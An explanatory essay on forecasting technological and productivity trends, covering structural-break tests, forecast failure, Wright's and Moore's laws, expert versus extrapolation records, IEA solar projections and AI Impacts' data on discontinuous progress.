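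In 2003, Andrews devised another test for changes at the end of a series, which checks whether a model's latest errors are unusually large compared with its earlier ones. van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, applied it to output per worker and ran simulations to measure how quickly it detects a change. It detected a lasting change of 0.7 percentage points in annual growth within five years about half the time. It detected a change of 1.4 points, which is as large as the average growth rate he gives, within two years slightly more than half the time. The test can also signal a change when growth has only become more erratic.

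American productivity in the 1990s shows how long it can take to recognize a change in trend. Economists now widely date the acceleration to the middle of the decade, but by one account that van Norden quotes, their estimates of long-run growth hardly changed until 1999 and then rose sharply in 2000. As late as 1998, the improvement still looked like part of the business cycle on standard tests. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, applied the newer tests to manufacturing productivity. Van Norden reports that Hansen found a significant shift, dated to around 1994 in some series and 1997 in others. In 2004 Ray Fair still argued that late 1995 was merely a low point in the cycle.

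Other apparent breaks disappeared. In the Canadian data available in 2001, van Norden found strong evidence that growth had changed in early 1999, but none of that evidence remained after statisticians revised their figures in May 2002. Revisions also produced evidence of breaks in the 1990s that nobody could have seen at the time. Estimates from a more elaborate model of American productivity were no steadier. In September 2006, the model gave a probability of well under 10% that the economy had been in a slow-growth phase early that year. By December 2008 the probability for the same quarter was over 95%, and fifteen months later it was below 60%.

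A significant break is not always worth including in a forecast. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, designed a test of whether a break is large enough to justify giving up the older data. In a large number of economic series, they found that such breaks were much rarer than the usual tests suggest. An earlier summary of this work, *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?* (2017), describes the required size as "very large". The threshold in the example was lower, at one standard error, because the forecaster knew the date of the break. By contrast, *A Comparison of Forecasting Procedures For Macroeconomic Series* finds that breaks matter for forecasting in the vast majority of the series it examines, but that no single way of modelling them works best throughout.

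### Why forecasts fail badly

In a forecast failure, a model that used to work starts missing repeatedly in the same direction, whereas ordinary errors go in both directions. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, sort the possible sources of error by whether they average out to zero. They identify unforeseen *location shifts* as the main cause of forecast failure. These are changes in a series' average level or average growth rate, so the term covers both jumps and bends.

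Many other faults do less harm. For example, a change in how quickly a series recovers from disturbances may be hard to detect, but it need not bias the forecasts. A model can also leave out relevant influences and still be right on average, as long as their average effect stays constant. Clements and Hendry add that whether there is a break depends partly on the model. If a growth rate changes when some input runs out, that is a break for a forecaster who only extends the past trend, but not for one whose model includes the input.

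Location shifts cause lasting forecast errors in models with a built-in equilibrium, which many economic models have. Suppose a series has fluctuated around 10, and a model estimates from its history that half of any gap from 10 closes each year. The series then moves permanently to 14. The model forecasts 12 for next year, as it would after a temporary disturbance. The outcome is 14, so the model forecasts 12 again, and its forecasts stay 2 too low until somebody re-estimates the equilibrium.

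The robust methods that Clements and Hendry favour replace the estimated equilibrium with the latest data. The simplest, a "double-differenced" forecast, assumes that the next change will equal the latest change. Like any method without advance warning, it misses the shift when it happens, but it soon adapts. In the example, it would forecast 14 again once the series had stayed at 14 for a year.

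However, robust methods also respond to random noise as if the trend had changed. Extending the latest yearly change is the same as estimating the growth rate from a one-year window. In the earlier example, this gives a mean squared error of 0.09 × (10 + 100) = 9.9 ten years ahead, almost as large as the 10.5 from ignoring a large break. One year ahead, it is only 0.18. The method is therefore much better suited to a forecaster who can correct the forecast next year than to a planner who has to commit for a decade.

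### The case for reverting to the old trend

Many forecasters expect growth to return to its long-run rate rather than continue at its recent one. One statistical argument for this is that people notice a trend when its latest values look unusual, and unusual values tend to owe more to luck than average. Forecasters should therefore adjust an estimate based on a few recent years part of the way back towards the long-run rate.

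How far a forecast should revert to the old growth rate depends on the size of real changes in that technology's growth rate. If the old rate is known and real changes are as likely to be up as down, with a typical size of v, the best estimate gives the recent average a weight of v²/(v² + s²/m) and the old rate the remainder. With s = 0.3 and four years of data (m = 4), the recent average gets a weight of 31% if v is 0.1, and 88% if v is 0.4. Full reversion to the old rate is right only if v is practically zero. Forecasters have to estimate v from the history of that technology or similar ones, because they cannot estimate it from the recent years.

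The other argument is that even a real change in the trend may not last. Shortages end, and so do bursts of investment. Suppose growth last year was 0.4 above its old rate. If half of this excess disappears each year, the quantity in ten years will be about 1.5 times what the old trend implies. If only a tenth disappears each year, it will be about 10 times what the old trend implies, and if the change is permanent, about 55 times. One or two years of data are compatible with all three cases.

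In a stronger form of reversion, the level itself returns to the trend line. Forecasting along a straight line fitted to the logarithms assumes that shocks are temporary, so a technology ahead of its line will grow more slowly until the line catches up. In the random walk model, a technology that gets ahead stays ahead on average. Farmer and Lafond prefer the random walk, partly because it gave better forecasts, especially at short horizons, but they concede that most of their series are too short to test the two models directly against each other.

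Reversion fails when whatever held growth near its old rate has changed for good. The forecaster then makes the same mistake as the model that kept predicting 12, and may take each new surprise as a reason to expect an even sharper correction. In 2000, the economist Robert Gordon attributed part of the American productivity revival to the business cycle. In 2003 he wrote that growth since then had refuted this view, though he thought it had been defensible on the earlier data. He could not have discovered the error from the long-run average alone. A planner who relies on reversion should be able to identify what is supposed to bring growth back down (or up) and check whether it still operates.

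### Combining forecasts as protection

Forecasters who can't date a break can average forecasts based on windows of many lengths. Pesaran and Pick, in *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, show that for a random walk whose drift has changed, this average always has a smaller bias than the forecast from the longest window. It also has a smaller mean squared error unless the break is very small. With 100 observations and no break, averaging raised the mean squared error by only about 1% of the variance of the shocks. With a break as large as one standard deviation of the shocks, averaging reduced the error by up to 40% of that variance. For breaks of 0.75 standard deviations, using only the data after the break did better still if the forecaster knew the date and had enough observations since. When the forecaster had to use a test to find the date, this method did worse than averaging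 at 0.75 standard deviations and better only at a full standard deviation.

Eklund and colleagues compared averaging with several alternatives in simulations. One was *monitoring*, which adds up forecast errors as they arrive and reacts when the sum crosses a threshold. Another was exponential weighting, which uses all the data but gives older observations less weight. The table shows typical errors relative to a forecast that always uses all the data, so values below 1 are improvements. The break is the largest upward shift in the simulations.

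| Method | No break | Large break |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, then switching gradually to new data | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Last 60 observations | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Last 20 observations | 1.09 | 0.58 |
| Exponential weights, slow decay | 1.04 | 0.63 |
| Exponential weights, fast decay | 1.25 | 0.58 |
| Average over all windows | 1.01 | 0.73 |

Averaging over windows is the cautious choice because it loses almost no accuracy when there is no break and achieves a good part of the possible improvement when there is one. Monitoring improved forecasts little in most of the simulations. However, these forecasts were for only one period ahead. Over the planning horizon of a power plant or chip factory, estimation errors and biases multiply, and the differences between methods could be much larger.

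Averaging works here because the break affects the forecasts differently. Forecasts from short windows depend little on the old growth rate, while those from long windows are less noisy. Averaging ten experts' forecasts does not reduce the error from the break if they all extend the same sixteen-year trend. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, plots forecasts of American inflation by the Federal Reserve and by a panel of professional forecasters. Both were too low throughout the 1970s and then too high for two decades, so averaging them would have made little difference.

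Changing the window does not help with a future break, because every window contains only the old growth rate. The error formula at the start of this section does not account for such breaks. Suppose the growth rate has a 5% chance each year of a lasting change, typically of 0.4 and equally likely in either direction. Over ten years this adds about 3.1 to the mean squared error, tripling the 1.5 that the formula gives for sixteen years of unbroken data. Over twenty years it adds 23 to an error of about 4. The addition grows roughly with the cube of the horizon, since the error from an early break accumulates over more years. For plans with long lead times, the error range therefore depends heavily on how often trends break, which forecasters cannot estimate from a single unbroken series.

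## Past technology forecasts checked against outcomes

A large collection of old forecasts shows how far off forecasters have been, including when trends broke. Researchers mostly test extrapolation by *hindcasting*. They fit a method to the data up to an earlier year, say 1985, forecast the following years and compare the forecasts with what happened. Experts are harder to test because they now know what happened after 1985, so researchers have to find forecasts that people wrote down at the time.

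### Extrapolating costs

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas by using earlier data to predict later, already known costs. They covered 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. Under one formula, a generalised Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Under another, Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage, the *learning rate*, every time cumulative production doubles. With a learning rate of 20%, a product that cost $100 after the first million units costs $80 after two million and $64 after four million. The other formulas used annual production (a measure of economies of scale), applied Wright's law with a one-year delay or combined several influences.

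Nagy and colleagues scored each forecast by the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and actual cost, so a forecast of double the true cost counted as badly as a forecast of half. Wright's law was the most accurate formula. Moore's law was slightly less accurate, mostly because it did worse at long horizons. A formula combining time with cumulative production fitted the past well but forecast so erratically that they dropped it from the comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, and beer, sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

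The two leading formulas, Wright's law and Moore's law, nearly tied because production of almost every technology in the data grew roughly exponentially. If production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, costs fall by about 7% a year, and both formulas give the same forecast. Their forecasts differ only when production growth changes. If solar panel production suddenly sped up, Wright's law would predict faster cost reductions and Moore's law would not. Nagy and colleagues say their database has too few such cases to decide between the two, but planners most need to know which formula to trust when a trend changes. Wright's law also gives the cost only for a given level of production, so planners who use it have to forecast production too.

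Farmer and Lafond tested only Moore's law, using data on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from six years of data. Once they allowed for the tendency of good years to follow good years, the errors grew with the forecast horizon about as fast as the random walk model predicts. Forecasts based on sixteen yearly changes were more accurate than those based on shorter records. Beyond eleven years, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, although few of the series were long enough to test this. Several series contain clear trend breaks, but they conclude that breaks were not large or common enough to make the method useless.

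Useful forecasts can still be very imprecise. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to project that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. The expected error was a factor of two in either direction for 2020 and about five for 2030.

### Which technologies get into the data

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. The 13 included crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity. Removing them was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster in the past would not have known which ones to remove.

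The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar panels were first put to practical use on a satellite in 1958. By 2013 the price of solar panels had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, while the cost of nuclear electricity had roughly doubled or tripled. Both technologies were new and promising to a planner in the late 1950s, but Farmer and Lafond's test included only one of them. They also cite a finding that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

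As a check, they repeated their analysis many times, each time removing a random half of the technologies, and the results hardly changed. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a few technologies, but the check can't detect a bias that all 53 share.

The data have other gaps. Both studies used whatever series were available, and Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures, which excludes products that failed early. Of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals. Many of the chemical series stop around 1972 because they come from a Boston Consulting Group book published that year. They don't cover the 1973 oil shock, which sharply raised the price of the industry's main raw material.

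The measured errors apply to technologies that kept improving and kept being measured. A planner who applies them to a new technology also has to account for the chance that it will turn out more like nuclear power, and these datasets provide very little evidence of how large that chance is.

### Experts against extrapolation

In an *expert elicitation*, researchers ask specialists for a best estimate of a future cost and for a range that should contain it. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared these estimates with forecasts from four versions of Moore's and Wright's laws. They found both kinds of forecast for six energy technologies and checked the forecasts against actual costs in 2019, at most ten years later.

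Extrapolation from historical trends did better than the experts' forecasts. Its medians were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, and its 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often. But costs fell faster than either method implied, and both methods' medians were too high for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the study by CMCC, an Italian climate research centre.

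Meng and colleagues attribute this to structural change across the energy sector, driven by policy, social and market forces. Those forces acted on all the technologies at once, so the six results are closer to one or two independent tests than to six. The researchers warn against concluding that models usually beat experts. The finding about ranges probably generalises better. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, report that retrospective reviews often find experts seriously overconfident, with outcomes falling outside their stated ranges too often.

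In a 2015 survey, *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs*, 163 leading specialists gave a median forecast that wind power costs would fall 24–30% by 2030. Onshore costs fell 28–36% between 2014 and 2019. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) compares the forecasts with outcomes and finds that costs fell below even the experts' low estimates, an outcome they had given only a 10% chance. The respondents who came closest had tended to give wider ranges.

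Extrapolating the long-run onshore trend would have underestimated the fall in costs. Berkeley Lab puts the learning rate over those five years at 35–46%, two to four times the long-run rate. It suggests competitive auctions, rapid growth in turbine size, and cheap finance and materials as causes, but says it can only speculate. Some studies had shown offshore costs rising between 2000 and 2014, so a forecaster who extended that trend would have predicted further increases. The experts correctly expected offshore costs to fall, but greatly underestimated how much.

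Battery forecasts show the same bias over a longer horizon. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks, which together put the price of battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Prices reached that level in 2024.

Part of the explanation may be social. Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz that "experts risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in costs in ten years, even though the cost of solar power had already fallen that fast. Experts who worry about this will adjust their forecasts towards what colleagues find believable. As their colleagues do the same, the error that their forecasts share grows.

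Forecasters who extrapolate past trends still have to choose which trend to use. *Levelized cost-based learning analysis of utility-scale wind and solar* reports that the cost of building a wind farm in the United States fell by 7% with each doubling of capacity, while the cost of the electricity fell by 15%, because it also depends on how much the turbines produce and how long they last. Applying the 7% rate to the 1982 electricity cost gives a figure for 2020 that is almost four times too high. A forecaster in 1982 could easily have chosen the wrong rate.

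Experts may do better when asked about a technology's characteristics instead of its future cost. In the method described in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation needs customising. The researchers then use the records of similar technologies to convert these ratings into learning rates. When they tested the method on past data for onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83–100% of actual costs. Three technologies are a small sample, and wide ranges would score well even if the method were poor, but it can at least be used for technologies too new to have a trend.

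### The IEA's solar projections

The IEA has underestimated the growth of solar power so regularly that the industry treats it as a running joke, pv magazine reports. A well-known chart compares projections from successive editions of the agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* with the solar capacity actually added worldwide each year. In edition after edition, the agency projects that yearly additions will stay roughly level after publication. Actual additions then turn out higher, so the next edition starts from a higher level and again projects little change.

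The agency corrected the level every year but hardly changed its assumption about growth. Its errors were therefore all in the same direction, which makes this a forecast failure in Clements and Hendry's sense.

The IEA replies that its scenarios are not forecasts. They show what would follow from a stated set of policies, so they are not refuted if governments later adopt stronger ones. This is a fair point, since subsidies in Germany and China did much to build the solar industry. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* agrees that many energy projections are conditional in this way, but adds that those meant to be realistic often fail too. Policy also doesn't explain all of the error. *The momentum of the solar energy transition* suggests that energy modellers in general missed solar's progress because they relied on outdated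 data, left out learning curves, and imposed maximum deployment levels and minimum costs. Modellers could have improved these choices about the technology without predicting any new law. Planners choosing between a gas plant and a solar farm also had few alternatives to reading the central scenario as a forecast.

Plain extrapolation would have given a very different answer. In 2014 the IEA published a scenario with high growth in renewables, in which solar panels supplied 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. It had recently raised this from 11%. Farmer and Lafond set a simple calculation beside it. Solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year for thirty years and total energy use by about 2.6%. Solar supplied 0.22% of the world's energy, and at those rates it would reach 20% after t years, where

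0.0022 × 1.425ᵗ = 0.2 × 1.026ᵗ.

The solution is 13.7 years, which meant 2027.

Solar panels supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the energy think tank Ember. Electricity generation uses roughly 40% of primary energy, so solar supplied about 3% of all energy. The extrapolated line implies 6–7% for that year, about twice as much, and 20% in 2027 is not realistic. The IEA's 16% in 2050 looks far too low, because reaching it now requires solar's share of electricity to grow by only about 3% a year. Since the extrapolation and the official scenario erred in opposite directions, a planner who considered both would have been better informed than one who relied on either.

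Farmer and Lafond offered their calculation only as a comparison, without an error estimate, and noted that production departs from exponential growth more systematically than costs do. They added that extending the growth of nuclear power in 1980 would have produced a far more optimistic forecast than anyone would make today. The solar case became famous because growth continued, so it doesn't show that exponential growth can always be trusted.

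### Long-range expert forecasts and how to grade them

The energy studies cover about ten years, but many planners need forecasts for twenty or thirty. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 statements from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and compared their accuracy with the few earlier results they could find. These included results for innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener predicted in 1967 for 2000 (Albright), technology forecasts that gave dates (Fye and co-workers), and scenarios for mental health care (Parente and Anderson-Parente).

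| Study | Years ahead | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 33 | The innovation had appeared by 2000 | About 80% in computers and communications, under 50% elsewhere |
| Fye and co-workers | 1–10 | The event came close to the forecast year | 38–39% |
| Fye and co-workers | 11 or more | The same | 14% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 30 | The scenario came true, or failed to, as predicted | 72% (13 of 18) |
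| Kott and Perconti | 20–30 | Experts' grades from 0 to 1 | 76% |

Kott and Perconti defined success differently from Fye and co-workers, so the table does not show that military forecasters were five times as good as those in the Fye study. Fye and co-workers counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year. A 1996 forecast for 2020 looks 24 years ahead, so the event would have to happen between about 2013 and 2027. A technology that appeared in 2005 would fail this test, but Kott and Perconti would count it as a success because it existed by 2020.

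Kott and Perconti's standard was lenient in other ways. A technology qualified if any country had tested a complete system, offered it for sale or used it experimentally, and graders could give partial credit. They argue that armies often wait for a war before buying new equipment, so counting purchases would confuse technology with politics. Their standard is sensible for a research manager deciding what to study, but a general who needs to know what the enemy will have in the field needs a stricter test.

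The percentage of statements judged correct also depends on how grades are converted. The average grade was 0.76. Counting statements with a grade of at least one half as correct gives 81%, and requiring more than one half gives 73%. Kott and Perconti also counted statements that pointed to an area of active and promising research, whether or not the system existed, which gives 89%.

Vague forecasts are easier to grade generously. A forecast such as "Robots will play a growing role in war" can hardly turn out false. Kott and Perconti excluded the vaguest statements, but their ten graders, all senior scientists working for the US Army, still had to guess what many of the remaining ones meant. Because the graders knew what had since been invented, they may have been tempted to read a forecast as predicting what actually happened.

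The statements also came from five publications, one of them a novel, that sometimes disagreed. One statement predicts that aircraft will carry lasers able to shoot down other aircraft, while another predicts that no ground or air platform will have laser weapons. A similar pair concerns electromagnetic guns. One statement in each pair is almost certain to be right, so such pairs push the score towards 50% regardless of the forecasters' knowledge.

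Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available". This can make a forecaster's score unfairly low or high. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten inventions a 30% chance. If three arrive, the forecaster judged the odds correctly but scores only 30%. If all ten arrive, the forecaster scores 100%, even though the predictions were much too cautious.

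The score's most serious omission, which Kott and Perconti acknowledge, is technologies that arrived without anybody on the list predicting them. Forecasters can reach 100% accuracy by predicting only developments that are almost certain. For a planner, an unpredicted weapon may be far worse than a predicted one that never appears.

Stating probabilities in advance avoids several of these problems. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored probability judgments from 1988 and 1997 on whether countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whether borders would change, over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster with time. So some knowledge remains useful over 25 years. However, the researchers deliberately chose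 things that seldom change, which gave forecasters a better chance than a fast-moving technology would.

### When the trend deserves the credit

In Kott and Perconti's data, statements about sensing, computing and communication scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.65 for statements about weapons, armour and vehicles. Albright found a similar gap for the 1967 predictions. He suggested that by 1967 computers and communications already showed sustained trends of growing capability and falling cost. If he is right, the high scores mostly reflect how long those trends lasted. Anyone who assumed in 1967 that computers would keep getting cheaper would have scored well on many of the same predictions without knowing whether the trend was about to break.

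The percentage of correct forecasts doesn't measure skill by itself. Parente and Anderson-Parente's panel was right about 13 of 18 scenarios. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the result is some evidence of skill. But beating chance is a low standard, because some of the scenarios may have been obvious to any informed person in 1981.

Comparing forecasters with a simple rule on the same questions shows whether their judgment adds anything. In Meng and colleagues' study, the experts did not improve on the historical trend for most of the technologies, and their narrow ranges made their forecasts worse. The offshore wind experts did improve on the trend, because they foresaw a change of direction that was absent from the historical record. Comparing specialists with generalists is similarly useful, since both groups made their forecasts under the same conditions.

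A successful forecast from Moore's law shows that progress continued at its old rate but doesn't explain why. In Farmer and Lafond's tests, extrapolation mostly worked because the trends mostly held. Some of the technologies for which it would have failed worst had dropped out of the sample.

### The rule of conservative forecasting

Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, argue that forecasters should be conservative, meaning consistent with cumulative knowledge about the past and present. They derive 28 guidelines from this rule. In the experiments they reviewed, ignoring a single guideline raised forecast errors by more than 40% on average. For extrapolation, they recommend using the longest relevant record. They also recommend *damping* a trend (forecasting less change than it implies) when the series is unstable, when known causes work against the trend,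 or when the forecast covers a longer period than the record.

Using long records worked well in the cases above. Farmer and Lafond's errors shrank as they used more years of data. Assuming a return to the long-run trend also worked for solar panels after 2009. Expensive materials had recently raised solar costs, but Nagy and colleagues treated the rise as temporary, and by 2013 panels cost only $0.82 per watt. Nuclear power also supports using long records, since people who kept forecasting cheap reactors were ignoring a record of rising costs.

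Damping has a mixed record. It would have slightly improved the longest of Farmer and Lafond's forecasts, which were too optimistic. It would have made the energy cost forecasts of the 2010s worse, because even undamped trends were too pessimistic for most of the technologies that Meng and colleagues studied. Solar panels, for example, had been getting cheaper by about 10% a year, which takes the price to 35% of its starting level after ten years. Damping that halved this rate would take it to only 60%. For solar's share of world energy, however, damping would have been right, because growth of 42.5% a year cannot continue once a technology supplies a large part of the market. Falling costs don't face this limit, although materials can set a minimum cost.

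Damping a trend is conservative in this sense, but it isn't always cautious. A company that builds gas plants loses most if solar power gets cheap quickly, so damping the solar trend makes its forecast look prudent but understates its main risk.

Offshore wind is a harder case for the rule. Recorded costs were rising, and projecting that trend forward would have been a mistake. Armstrong, Green and Graefe could answer that cumulative knowledge also includes the falling costs of onshore wind and what engineers knew about larger turbines, which would have justified forecasting a fall. But if so, the rule no longer determines which forecast is the conservative one. A forecaster in 2014 had to judge, without hindsight, whether the offshore industry's own record or its resemblance to the onshore industry was the better guide.

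## Historical data on how often technological trends break

A single unbroken series can't show how often trends break, so researchers have to count breaks across many technologies. *Discontinuous progress investigation*, by the research group AI Impacts (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), attempts this for metrics ranging from building height to explosive power. It counts jumps in level and mentions changes in growth rate only in passing.

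### How to measure a jump in years

AI Impacts takes each new record in a series and compares it with the trend in the earlier records, which it usually treats as linear or exponential. The size of a jump is the number of years that the old trend would have needed to make the same progress, minus the years that actually passed:

jump = (progress since the last record) / (earlier progress per year) − (years since the last record).

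Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, are a simple example of a trend breaking. The higher that temperature is, the easier they are to use. The first one, found in 1911, worked below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record was 35 K in 1986, so it had risen by about 0.41 K a year. In 1987 a new material reached 93 K. At the old rate, the extra 58 K would have taken about 141 years (58/0.41) instead of one, so the new record was about 140 years ahead of the trend.

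AI Impacts calls a jump *large* if it equals at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and *robust* if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, many jumps are unsurprising because the earlier data are too sparse or erratic to show what the next record should be. The counts below cover 38 trends from 21 case studies.

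| | At least 10 years | At least 100 years | At least 100 years and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 12 |

There are fewer events than jumps because one event can break several records. The ten events in the last column are the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun (a German cannon of the First World War), the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and the 1987 superconductor. Some famous inventions are missing, such as penicillin, which caused no jump in the trend for syphilis deaths because they were already falling fast.

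### Four routes to a large jump

Nuclear weapons used a new physical effect. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives improved from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice. The Fat Man bomb of 1945 had about 4,500 times the power. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equalled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or over 3,000 with other assumptions about the trend. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, suggests that engineers could not have got there through a series of slightly better explosives, because nuclear reactions release about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones and there is nothing in between.

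Early nuclear bombs each cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to make (in 2014 dollars), or about $111,000 with the development programme included. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton. This comparison shows no sign of a jump in explosive power per dollar, though it is rough because the TNT figure leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, shows how a threshold can turn steady progress into a jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts the top speed of the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner in 1909. If that aeroplane could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But a non-stop crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles, and by the time aeroplanes could fly that far, they were about four times as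 fast as the liners. All their progress in speed since 1903 therefore entered the Atlantic record at once, as a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate. The general airspeed record shows no jump of even ten years in that period.

A simplified calculation shows why such jumps can be so large. Suppose ships and aeroplanes start at the same speed, and ships gain 1% each year while aeroplanes gain 10%, both on a logarithmic scale. If aeroplanes lack the range to compete for the first sixteen years, they enter the record with a lead of 16 × 9% = 144% on that scale, a factor of about four. The record then jumps by as much as ships would gain in 144 years, although both technologies have stayed on their own trends.

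The ICBM also had to pass a range threshold, but its range depended on its speed. A ballistic missile's engines fire only at the start of its flight, and it then coasts like a thrown stone. If air resistance and the Earth's curvature are ignored, its greatest range is v²/g, where v is the launch speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Covering 1,600 miles requires a launch speed of about 5 kilometres per second, which gives a horizontal speed of roughly 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' Atlantic series before the missile flew at 288 knots. A slow missile could not have crossed the ocean, so the first one to cross was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin.

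AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates the missile's speed at about 10,000 knots and the jump at about 500 years. The speed is uncertain, but a missile slow enough to bring the jump below 100 years would have travelled less than 300 kilometres. Grace argues that someone watching the trends could plausibly have predicted this jump, because rocket speeds were growing faster than aircraft speeds and the formula gives the speed at which a rocket becomes intercontinental.

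The 1987 superconductor began a period of faster progress. The accepted theory seemed to rule out superconductors above about 30 K. In 1986, the first of a new family of ceramics only slightly exceeded this limit. The second reached 93 K a year later, and by 1993 the record at ordinary pressure was 133 K.

The record temperature for superconductivity rose by 14 K a year from 1986 to 1993. A forecaster who extended that trend would have predicted room-temperature superconductors by about 2004. But Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures* reports that the 1993 record stood for more than thirty years. The new record is 151 K, according to Sabine's Newsletter, so the average gain since 1993 is about 0.5 K a year, close to the rate before 1986. AI Impacts gives a faster rate of 5.7 K a year after 1986, but its series extends to 2015 and includes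 a material that superconducts only under extreme pressure.

Grace counted fifteen trends whose growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She warns that this was a quick observation and needs checking. If the pattern holds, a planner who has just seen a jump should consider faster growth more likely than the old trend alone would suggest. Sparse data may explain part of the pattern, though, because a trend that bends upwards between two widely spaced measurements looks like a jump at the second.

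### From counts to a base rate

About a third of the trends in the table contain a large, robust jump, but they are not a representative sample of all technological trends. AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of possible jumps by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google for images of abrupt graphs, then favoured cases that looked discontinuous and had usable data. The group therefore describes its frequencies as a "loose upper bound" for similar trends. The true frequencies could also be higher, because AI Impacts examined some trends only for short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

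AI Impacts' earlier page *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* described jumps of more than ten years as rare on "natural and desirable metrics". After the larger investigation, Grace concluded that such jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, independent researcher Nuño Sempere tried to reduce the selection problem by looking at fifty technologies chosen roughly at random. He put the share with a big jump at 8% to 24%, and the yearly chance of a jump at about 1% for technologies that ever have one. His sample is more useful for estimating a base rate, but his measurements are weaker. The database behind the estimate (Sempere, 2020, *Added techprior database*) records judgments based on Wikipedia histories. For aviation, it lists a big jump with the Wright brothers on the grounds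 that they were "more analytical and capable" than their predecessors.

Even with AI Impacts' data alone, a planner could reach very different estimates of how likely a jump is in the next ten years.

| Basis of the estimate | Rate | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, all years of all series together | 0.02% a year | 0.2% |
| AI Impacts, average of the trends' yearly rates | 0.1% a year | 1% |
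| Sempere, any technology | 1% a year for 8–24% of technologies | 0.8–2.3% |
| AI Impacts, share of new data points | 1.4% per data point | 13% with one data point a year |

The first row is low because some series include thousands of years with hardly any data. The last row may suit a modern technology better, since new records now come quickly, but it assumes that a record set soon after the previous one is as likely to be a jump as one set a century later. The middle rows agree partly by coincidence, because Sempere's "big" jumps need not represent 100 years of progress.

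Measuring jumps in years also makes them harder to find in fast-moving technologies. If a quantity doubles every two years, a 100-year jump means multiplying it by about a million billion. The longest suspension bridge span grew by about 1.1% a year before the George Washington Bridge, so on an exponential trend a 100-year jump means only tripling the span. A sudden fourfold improvement in computer chips would upset many plans, but on a two-year doubling trend it would be a jump of only four years and would not appear in the counts. The absence of ten-year jumps in AI Impacts' chess and image recognition series is therefore only weak evidence that AI progress is smooth.

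The investigation looked for unusually fast progress, so its data leave out trends that slowed or stopped. In separate work on plateaus, AI Impacts reports that the land speed record did not improve for 12 years from 1909, 24 years from 1939 and 27 years from 1970. Those plateaus make up 63 of the roughly 100 years in the series. A planner who used only the counts of jumps would allow for sudden acceleration but overlook long periods without progress.

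### Thin data and the choice of curve

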